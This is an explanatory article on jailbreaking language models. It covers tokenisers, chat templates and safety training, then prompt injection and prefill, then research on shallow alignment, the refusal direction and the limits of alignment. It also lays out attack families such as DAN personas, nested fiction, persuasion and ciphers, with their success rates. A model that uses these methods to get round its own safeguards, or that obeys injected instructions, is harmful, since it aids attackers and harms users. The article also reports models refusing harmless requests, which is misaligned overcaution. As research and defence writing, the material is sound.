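# Jailbreaks of language models and the under-trained tokens that make them misbehave

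## Tokens, safety training and what counts as a jailbreak

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Companies that offer one as a chatbot or coding assistant train it to refuse some requests, such as help with writing malware, and often add further checks. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that gets the model to help anyway. People have been writing jailbreaks, and developers have been patching against them, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Glitch tokens cause a stranger kind of failure. They are odd fragments of text that a model cannot handle correctly, such as ones it cannot repeat.

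### One question, from text to answer

The gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, receive text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens (chunks that are often a short word or part of a longer one) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's guide to the models (2025) uses the example "What is 2 + 2?", in which "What is 2 + 2" becomes seven numbers: 4827, 382, 220, 17, 659, 220, 17. The digit 2 is 17 both times, and the space before it is a separate token, 220. The plus sign's token, 659, includes the space before it. In OpenAI's sample, the question mark shares a token with the quotation mark after it.

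The model then looks up each number in a table and retrieves the token's embedding, a long list of numbers that training has adjusted and that represents the token in all further computation. Layer after layer combines the embeddings of everything in the text so far. At the end comes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, which a standard formula turns into probabilities:

p(token t comes next) = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

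The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Writing "2 + 2 = 4." takes eight draws, and a ninth produces a marker that stops the process. The software usually draws at random instead of always taking the most likely token, so the same prompt can get different answers on different tries, and a model that refuses a request nine times may answer it on the tenth.

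### Where the vocabulary comes from

Many language models use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that translation systems could handle words absent from their training data. The adapted method starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats.

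Their sample code uses a tiny text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of a word.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | "newest" is now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none yet | | | n e w e s t · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· |

Several pairs tie at nine, and the code takes the first one it finds. The vocabulary now has fourteen entries: ten letters, the end mark and three merges. The word "lowest" never occurs in the text, but the tokeniser can already write it as l, o, w, est·. Many current tokenisers run the same loop on bytes instead of characters, so they can encode any text. They also make many more merges, and the gpt-oss vocabulary has about 200,000 entries.

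The developer fixes this list before training the model, and some entries may appear only rarely in the training data. Sennrich and colleagues described a small version of this problem in a footnote. If every "safeguar" in the text merges into "safeguard", the shorter piece stays in the vocabulary but never appears. They found no such piece in their tests, but in large models, such leftover pieces are one source of glitch tokens.

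### Who is speaking

According to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*, all language models "continue a sequence of tokens", whether or not they have had chat training. A conversation is therefore one long sequence, and the software marks who wrote each part using a format called a chat template. In the gpt-oss template, each message consists of an opening marker, the name of a role, a second marker, the text and a closing marker. Each marker is a special token with its own number. The roles, in descending order of authority when instructions conflict, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. After the user's question, the software adds an opening marker and the word "assistant", and leaves the rest of the message for the model to continue.

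For the sum, the model first writes a short working note ("Simple arithmetic. Provide answer.") in a channel labelled "analysis", then gives the answer in a channel labelled "final". OpenAI warns developers not to show users the analysis channel because it did not train the model to the same safety standards there as in the final channel.

Training teaches a model to treat speakers differently, but the wording of a text can override that training, even when role markers identify the speaker. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal state, the role it assigns to each token. In a short chat about gardening, the classifiers gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct markers,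 83% with no markers, and 85% when all the text was marked as the user's. These figures come from one conversation on one model, gpt-oss-20b, but a comparison across several models pointed the same way.

### What safety training adds

Training starts with pretraining on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. When a base model receives a harmful question, it continues the text the way documents containing such questions tend to continue, so it may well answer.

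Developers then train the base model to behave as an assistant. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the supervised stage, the model trains on example conversations, some of which show a harmful request and a polite refusal. Each example makes the tokens of its reply more likely after that kind of request. In the reinforcement stage, the model produces several answers to a prompt, and people say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences as a score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers replace part of the human judging with an AI model that applies written principles.

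A refusal is a string of tokens like any other, one that training has made likely after certain inputs. Safety training is not designed to delete what the model learned in pretraining about subjects such as chemistry and programming. That knowledge is still in the weights, and a jailbreak only has to provide a context in which a refusal is no longer the likely continuation.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

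Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Researchers also use the word for manipulations that need no clever prompt, such as writing the start of the model's answer or retraining its weights. The wider sense is more useful because all these methods give the attacker help that the safeguards are meant to withhold.

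Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking and is often confused with it. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term, reserves it for attacks on applications that combine a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to upload the user's passwords. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. Ye and colleagues tested almost this scenario, with a file of secrets on the machine and a hidden command in the page. Plain injected commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%.

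Pillar Security points out that two standard catalogues of security threats, OWASP's top ten for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 attacks and 63 defences, count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets the system to break an explicit safety policy, so diverting an assistant from one permitted task to another does not qualify. This seems the most workable rule because it depends on what the attack achieves, regardless of where its text entered the system.

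### The model and the system around it

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards, for use in defensive cybersecurity. Much of the difference was outside the model's weights. Fable 5 had safeguard classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check the conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic also lists access controls and later monitoring of use among its layers of protection.

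An attack on a deployed system like Fable 5 has to get past every layer of protection that acts in time to stop it, while an experiment on a bare model tests only the model's safety training. Published success rates often come from bare models, so they are weak evidence of how well products with classifiers resist jailbreaks. Similarly, a product that resists jailbreaks well may contain a model that would fail without the other layers.

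### What the attacker can touch

Attackers differ in how much of the token sequence they control. A chat user controls the text of their own messages. A developer using a company's programming interface (API) can usually write the standing instructions as well. Some models also let the developer write the start of the answer, called a prefill, which the model then continues. Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, which found prefill attacks "sometimes effective" and noted that the API allowed them but the chat app did not. Anthropic removed prefill in its 4.6 models.

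Someone who downloads an open-weight model can rewrite the chat template, read the internal states, use the weights to calculate which input changes would make a refusal less likely, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. The download doesn't include any classifier that ran on the developer's servers. Researchers call attacks that use the weights white-box, and attacks that only send inputs and read outputs black-box. An attack found on an open-weight model sometimes also works on a closed one (this is called transfer), so white-box research matters even for companies that never release their weights.

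### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful answers, as scored by a judge / requests (or attempts) made

A person or, more often, another model judges whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Ye and colleagues used a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. Unmodified requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4% of the time on six OpenAI models. An attack that imitated the style of the model's reasoning succeeded on 17 to 52% of requests against the GPT-5 models, and on more than 80% against o4-mini and the gpt-oss models. The figures for standard jailbreaks came from OpenAI's documents, so they are not strictly comparable with those for the new attack.

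An attack's success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per request or per attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 2% per attempt, a hundred attempts give 87%. Real attempts are not independent (a model may refuse some requests every time), but a paper that allows many tries per request will still report a much higher rate than one that allows a single try. Mia and colleagues found that, in systems that act through tools, a filter can clean up the final answer while the planning, memory or tool use behind it remains unsafe, so a low success rate on final answers can miss much of the damage.

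A success rate should also come with a description of the range of requests the jailbreak works on. A method that works every time on a single question is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Companies worry about universal jailbreaks far more, because a serious attack usually takes many steps and the attacker needs help with each. Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break an early set of its classifiers, and they found one universal jailbreak.

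### From role play to layered defences

The first jailbreaks of ChatGPT, in late 2022, mostly used role play, in which users asked the model to act as a character with no rules. Corin (2023), in *LLM Prompt Injection*, recalled that early on, telling the model to disregard its instructions could be enough, and guessed that OpenAI was responding with changed prompts and extra filters. In 2023 researchers began to automate jailbreaking by using a model's weights to search for strings of text that suppress refusals. Giarrusso and colleagues still listed role play among the most used techniques in 2025.

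*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) extracts 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers and finds the best-known search method under 29 different names. Attacks meant to get past safety training fell from 92% of the total in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while attacks that hijack a system's tools rose from 5% to 16%. A language model did most of the sorting, and people who checked a sample of 200 found that it had classified 92% correctly.

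On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government acted because Amazon researchers had reported getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow jailbreak at most and said that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal one. Anthropic also suspected that no developer can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

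Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request and without pay, doubted that there had been a jailbreak. In the account Willison quotes, the model refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which is what defenders need it to do. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said the Amazon technique fell within that margin. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also reported that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

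## Why safety training can be bypassed

Researchers have several explanations for why so many inputs get past safety training. Some concern what the training rewards and which inputs it covers. Others concern which parts of the answer or of the model it affects. These explanations overlap a good deal, and nobody has shown that any one of them explains every jailbreak.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

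*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In the paper's main example, the user makes a harmful request and asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, harmless phrase. Training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in the pretraining text, so the model goes on to answer.

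Researchers tested whether the wording of the jailbreak prompts matters by changing it. GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 harmful prompts with the cheerful opening and 2 with a plain greeting in its place. Rules that forbade the usual vocabulary of refusal worked on 8 prompts, and reversing those rules worked on none. The first comparison is thin evidence that the wording matters, but the second is better.

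Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can follow requests in forms it never saw refused in training. For example, GPT-4 had learned Base64, a standard code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, it complied with 34% of the harmful prompts. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input.

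Attacks that combined both principles worked best. One combination worked on 94% of the prompts for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude v1.3, and for every prompt, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. It even refused a harmless request framed as role play, but this resistance did not protect it from the other attacks.

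Wei and colleagues' argument about scale still applies, although these models are long out of date. They expected both problems to persist in larger models. The reinforcement stage can include a penalty for drifting from the base model, which creates a trade-off between safety and text prediction. Each new ability also gives attackers another form of request that safety training may have missed. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a harmful request written in it.

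The weakness of this account is that almost any successful jailbreak can be attributed to one of its two causes after the fact. Its proposers could confirm it only indirectly, because they could not see the models' weights or training data. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) uses both causes to explain attacks spread over several messages, arguing that the model follows instructions from turn to turn and that safety training contains few such conversations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the account a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for these failures as still insufficiently understood. Researchers continue to use it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, combines attacks that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination is further from anything in its safety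 training.

### The first few tokens of the answer

Language models usually refuse in the first few words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from 2023, began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes these opening words.

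Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to express how far one probability distribution lies from another. Take a harmful request x and a complete harmful answer y. At position k, give both the safety-trained model and its base model the request and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer, then compare their predictions for the next token:

D_k = Σ_v p_safe(v | x, y_<k) · log [ p_safe(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

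The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D_k is zero if the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Qi and colleagues found that even a base model can look safe if its answers open with a refusal. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 5.4% when its answer had to start with "I cannot fulfill". Training can therefore produce a model that passes ordinary safety tests by changing little more than its opening words. In the extreme case, the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0, and the rest of the answer, given that token, has probability 1. The whole answer then has probability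 0, but an attacker who can supply the first token gets the rest. Prefill attacks write the start of the answer for the model, and they succeeded more than half the time once the researchers supplied enough of it. An attacker can also draw many samples with unusual settings until one answer doesn't open with a refusal, though this is slower.

Qi and colleagues think training stops so early in the answer because of the examples it uses. People who write refusals for training do not begin by complying, and in the reinforcement stage a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the problem to next-token prediction itself. After a few words of refusal, a base model already gives high probability to the rest of it, so training on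 the later tokens changes the model little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive more of the training signal.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of their claim. If the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of its predictions to changes in the weights is at most a constant times √(2ε), which is small when ε is small. But in their measurements the average probability was around 0.5, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is too loose to rule anything out. They treat the theorem as an idealisation.

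As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. The examples had up to 100 harmful tokens before the refusal, and the researchers mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as they had hoped. The success rate of prefill attacks dropped below 5%, and that of attacks through unusual sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. An automated search for strings that suppress refusals fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

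Safety training that protects more of the opening can still be bypassed later in the response. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal and found that the model could go on to give a harmful answer, even after many tokens of refusing. They propose training the model to recover from such passages wherever they occur.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a different design, in which the model learns to assess the conversation before it answers. The divergence produced by training then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision and fades afterwards. Overwriting that decision still makes the reply safer or less safe, so an attacker who could do so would have considerable control over the reply. However, the training also made the reply itself more resistant to attack.

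### The refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the model. At each layer, a model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. The list starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it. A direction is a fixed pattern in that list, and an activation can contain more or less of it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such a direction as a difference of means. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

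r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They did this at every layer, for each template token that follows the user's instruction. From these candidates they kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out instructions while changing little else. Two edits then test it, where x is an activation and r̂ is r scaled to length 1:

removing the direction: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

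adding the direction: x′ = x + r

The researchers tried removing and adding the direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing it at every layer and token led the models to answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Editing the weights in a way equivalent to removing the direction changed the scores of the largest model in each family by at most 1.5 points on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic.

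The weight edit was less effective on Llama-2-7B when the model had its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. The edited model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with that prompt, compared with 79.9% with no system prompt. On that model, something besides the direction removed by the edit was still producing refusals.

Arditi and colleagues also used the direction to study a jailbreak, a nonsense string that makes Qwen 1.8B comply when added after a harmful request. With the string present, activation along the direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. Arditi and colleagues note that they studied only one string on one small model.

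Later papers cast doubt on the idea that a *single* direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. Typical pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are at right angles.

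Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Removing the safety direction nearly ended refusals on safety grounds, but the models still turned down roughly 30 to 50% of the vague or impossible requests. The existence of several directions hardly matters to an attacker, because removing one is enough to switch off most of the refusals that stand in the way.

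### Whether a jailbroken model still registers the harm

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Because the models refused nearly every harmful request, the direction could represent refusal, harm or some mixture of the two, as they acknowledge. The distinction matters for defence because a detector on the model's internal states could still catch a jailbreak that only breaks the link between harm and refusal.

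In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activation of a prompt's last token at each layer. After the first few layers, the classifiers distinguished harmful from normal prompts with over 95% accuracy. They did about as well on base models, which suggests that models learn the distinction in pretraining. Other classifiers sorted prompts into normal, plainly harmful and jailbreak prompts with 97 to 100% accuracy by the sixth layer.

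Next, the researchers translated activations from later layers directly into words. In safety-trained models, harmful prompts produced negative words from about the middle layers onward, and jailbreaks blurred or reversed this pattern. Base models did not show it. To test whether this step affects the answers, they copied a layer-23 activation from harmless prompts into the processing of harmful ones. The rate of harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 72.9% in Vicuna-13B, but only from 0 to 1.7% in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

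In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreak and benign prompts also produced distinguishable internal representations in the eight models they tested, including base models and one without its refusal mechanism. They caution that a layer where these representations differ clearly isn't necessarily a cause of the jailbreak.

A classifier trained on labelled jailbreaks can succeed by detecting their form, such as role-play instructions or strings of nonsense, so neither set of classifiers shows that a model registers harm in a jailbreak. Success on base models, which have no refusals to bypass, suggests that this is happening. Zhou and colleagues report that their three-way classifiers do no better than chance before the first layer, and take this as a sign that the method does not overfit. This is weak evidence, because at that stage the last token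 of every prompt in chat format is the same template token, so the classifiers receive identical inputs and cannot beat chance.

Studies that look for harm and refusal separately give better evidence. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harm direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it, and showed by intervening that the two are separate mechanisms. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the harm signal remained. *HARC* (2026) finds a similar split across five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions differ most in the late layers. *HARC* hypothesizes that certain jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

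So under some jailbreaks, the model probably still produces a signal that the request is harmful. This may not be true of others. The three attack methods that Zhou and colleagues used leave the harmful request in readable words, and most of the prompts that Kadali and Papalexakis used are persona and role-play instructions. A request in code might never produce the harm signal at all, as one would expect from mismatched generalisation.

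### The impossibility argument

All this leaves open whether better training could close the gaps for good. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that it could not, and they offer a proof. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the small weight that P₋ has before any prompt. A prompt shifts these weights in the way that evidence shifts odds. Each sentence that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises the odds of P₋. The proof assumes that sentences drawn from P₋ favour it by more than some fixed amount β on average (β is a lower limit on the KL divergence per sentence), so that each one multiplies the odds by roughly e^β. However small α is, enough sentences will overcome it. To bring the model's behaviour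 to within ε of the bad component's level, on a scale from −1 to 1, there is a prompt of length

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the attack needs about five sentences. Its length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. A fixed protective prompt lengthens the attack in proportion to the prompt's length, and choosing the best of m answers adds (log m)/β sentences.

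Any distribution can be split into a mixture, so the argument depends on the conditions placed on the parts. P₋ has to behave badly after every possible prompt, it has to stay distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes, and α has to be above zero. Bad answers always have some probability, because the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives a token exactly zero. But this is a much weaker condition than having a component that behaves badly in every context, and Wolf and colleagues know of no natural way to extract such a component from a real model.

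The researchers used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour, as a stand-in for their experiments. Prompts sampled from this copy made the original model show the behaviour after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicts. However, the behaviours tested were agreeableness and views on immigration, which are very different from detailed help with a crime. The researchers also estimated that β was five times higher in the chat model than in the base model. They conjecture that safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

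Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt can still elicit a behaviour that training has made rare, provided that the behaviour belongs to a component of the assumed kind. They also conclude that an adversarial prompt or conversation can reverse any realistic safety training of a model with fixed weights, but this goes further than the theorem. They score only the next sentence, so the proof does not guarantee that an attacker can get a long answer that is correct or useful. The proof also leaves out safeguards around the model, such as classifiers or a cap on prompt length.

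### Which attacks each explanation predicts

The explanations lead one to expect different attacks, and also different places where those attacks should fail.

| Explanation | Attack it predicts | Where the attack should fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competing objectives | Harmless-looking instructions that leave no room for a refusal | When the instructions still allow one |
| Mismatched generalisation | Codes, rare languages and odd formats | On models too weak to read them |
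| Shallow safety training | Prefill, repeated sampling and anything else that gets past the opening words | On models trained to break off a harmful answer |
| Refusal direction | Edits to activations or weights, and strings that suppress the direction | When refusals also depend on something else, as in Llama-2-7B |
| Impossibility argument | Long prompts in the manner of the unwanted behaviour | When the system caps the length of prompts |

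Many attacks fit more than one row. For example, telling a model how to begin its answer makes two objectives conflict and also gets the model past the opening words, so the attack's success doesn't show which explanation is right. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studies a similar case, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B must answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects with a single letter. This format leaves no room for a refusal, and the study uses the refusal direction to examine the effect inside the models.

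Mismatched generalisation is the explanation that comes closest to covering glitch tokens, but it makes no clear prediction about them. It applies to inputs that the model learned to handle in pretraining but that safety training missed. The model had little or no chance to learn a token that was rare or absent in pretraining, so putting one into a harmful request may stop the model from understanding the request as well as from refusing it.

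## Attacks written in ordinary language

Many jailbreaks can be typed into a chat window, usually in sentences that anyone can read, without access to the model's weights or any special software. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The tasks ranged from eliciting biased or dangerous text to extracting a secret word from the system prompt. The researchers labelled 1,364 conversations with every technique they contained, so one conversation can count under several techniques.

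| Family | What the user does | Conversations | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulated context | Builds up to the request with examples, false premises or small steps | 198 | 17.2% |
| Personas and fiction | Sets up a character, a story or a harmless-looking purpose | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, cites authority or appeals to feelings | 250 | 14.4% |
| Overload | Buries the request in a long or complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
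| Conflicting goals | Adds instructions that clash with refusing | 624 | 11.9% |
| Claimed privileges | Claims to be an administrator, or that the model is already unlocked | 100 | 11.0% |
| Disguise | Encodes, misspells or translates the request | 139 | 9.4% |
| None | Asks directly | 110 | 6.4% |

The ranking is weak evidence of how well each family of attacks works. The students chose their own techniques, and attempts at one task (getting the model to break arbitrary rules in its system prompt) succeeded 48% of the time, which skewed the totals. Still, direct requests did worst, even though the model was easy to attack.

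### Personas and fictional frames

In a persona attack, the user asks the model to play a character who would answer, such as a criminal or an AI without rules. A fictional frame puts the request inside a story, a game or a supposed research project. The request hardly changes, but the answer now seems to come from someone else or to have no real consequences. Staying in character and finishing a story are ordinary instructions, so both attacks are cases of competing objectives. Pretraining text also presumably contains few examples of a villain breaking character to refuse.

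The best-known persona prompts are the DAN ("Do Anything Now") family, which combine a fictional frame with instructions that conflict with refusing. They worked in 7 of 22 conversations in the Italian challenge, about twice the rate for personas and fiction as a whole. Developers have trained models against role play for years, and the early resistance of Claude v1.3 suggests some success.

Small open-weight models remain vulnerable. Mia and colleagues tested DeepInception, a 2023 attack that nests one fictional scene inside another, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The attack succeeded on 42% of harmful requests. When they added each of 16 defences separately, the success rate ranged from 0 to 44%, so at least one defence did not lower it.

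Fictional framing works much less well against a well-protected product. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 28 jailbreaks against Claude models up to Opus 4.6. Nineteen were ciphers, and the other nine used role play, prompt injection and similar methods. They ran 25 harmful biology prompts through each jailbreak and scored the exchanges with Anthropic's deployed safeguard classifier. The classifier blocked nearly every exchange for most of the jailbreaks, and role play is not among the exceptions they name. This result doesn't show how often the models would have refused without the classifier.

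A research pretext can still be part of an attack that works on recent commercial models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) turns jailbreaking research itself into an attack and reports consistently high success on models from several developers, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But in the attack's most reliable version, an auxiliary stage first generates material and the target then fills in the rest through a tool call, so the success can't be attributed to the pretext alone. Personas and fiction still work alone on small open-weight models, but on the strongest systems the evidence is better for combinations.

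### Persuasion

A persuasive prompt states the request openly and gives the model reasons to grant it. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) took 40 techniques from social science, including logical argument, expert endorsement, compliments and threats. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite any harmful request using a named technique.

Zeng and colleagues' first experiment used 42 requests that GPT-3.5 refused when they were put plainly. With 20 versions of each request for every technique, this made 33,600 prompts. Logical appeals and claims of authority worked best, succeeding over 60% of the time in some categories of harm, while threats had little effect. Fraud and illegal activity were the easiest categories, and hate and violence the hardest. The researchers think this is because developers have clearer guidelines for recognising hateful text.

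The paper's headline result comes from a second experiment on 50 requests. The researchers tried all 40 techniques in turn until one worked, for up to ten rounds, or 400 attempts per request. They succeeded on 92% of requests with Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 and 94% with GPT-3.5. The rate on GPT-4 was already 88% after three rounds, or at most 120 attempts. If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, a chance of just under 2% would produce that 88%. The first experiment shows that the best techniques do much better than 2%, but the headline figure is a poor guide to how well a single persuasive message would work.

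Zeng and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be easier to persuade, because GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5, though the gap after three rounds was one request out of 50. Claude 1 and Claude 2 never complied in three rounds, which the researchers tentatively attribute to Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training. To explain why persuasion works on models, they point out that models learn from human writing, which contains a lot of persuasion.

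Newer open-weight models are still susceptible to persuasion. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) had an uncensored model rewrite 520 harmful requests according to seven principles of influence, such as scarcity and authority. The rewrites raised the success rate from 2% to 30% on Gemma 3, from 1% to 29% on Phi-4, from 20% to 46% on Llama 3 and from 21% to 66% on DeepSeek-R1.

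These comparisons slightly favor persuasion, because a request counted as a success if any of its seven persuasive versions worked, while the plain request had one chance. But the extra chances probably don't explain the gain, since the logical appeal from Zeng and colleagues' set, used alone, had success rates of 39% on Phi-4 and 73% on DeepSeek-R1. A bigger problem is that many of the successful answers from Llama 3 and Phi-4 must have contained little that would help anyone. On a scale from 0 to 1 for useful harmful detail, responses to the persuasive prompts averaged 0.08 for Llama 3 and 0.11 for Phi-4, compared with 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1.

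*IndicSafeEval* (2026) found much the same ranking of techniques on open models in English and several Indian languages. Authority, misrepresentation and logic worked best, and hate speech was again harder to obtain than procedural or technical help. So persuasion alone still works on open-weight models. Neither of these newer studies covers the leading closed models, and the early Claude results suggest training can make a large difference.

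### Ciphers, pictures, languages and verse

A disguise changes the form of a request but not its meaning. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) dates the main variants to within a few months of each other, with a cipher attack on GPT-4 in August 2023, an attack through languages with little training data in October 2023, and ArtPrompt in February 2024. ArtPrompt hides only the sensitive words, drawing each one as a picture made of keyboard characters. Verse is a milder disguise because anyone can still read the request, but it also differs from the plain questions on which models learn to refuse.

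All of these attacks rely on mismatched generalisation, so they work only if the model can interpret a disguised request that its safeguards miss. Both conditions have been changing. On Llama-3.1-8B with no added defence, Mia and colleagues measured 40% success for the cipher attack. Fourteen of their 16 defences reduced that to zero, and the other two reduced it to 2% and 6%. Two of the fourteen hardly count, because they also refused every harmless request in a separate test. Nested fiction worked against many more of the same defences than the cipher did.

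Ciphers also make the model's answers worse, which matters to an attacker who wants correct instructions. Zhu and colleagues measured this loss by applying the 28 jailbreaks to ordinary multiple-choice science questions and comparing the scores with those for the plain questions. They tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

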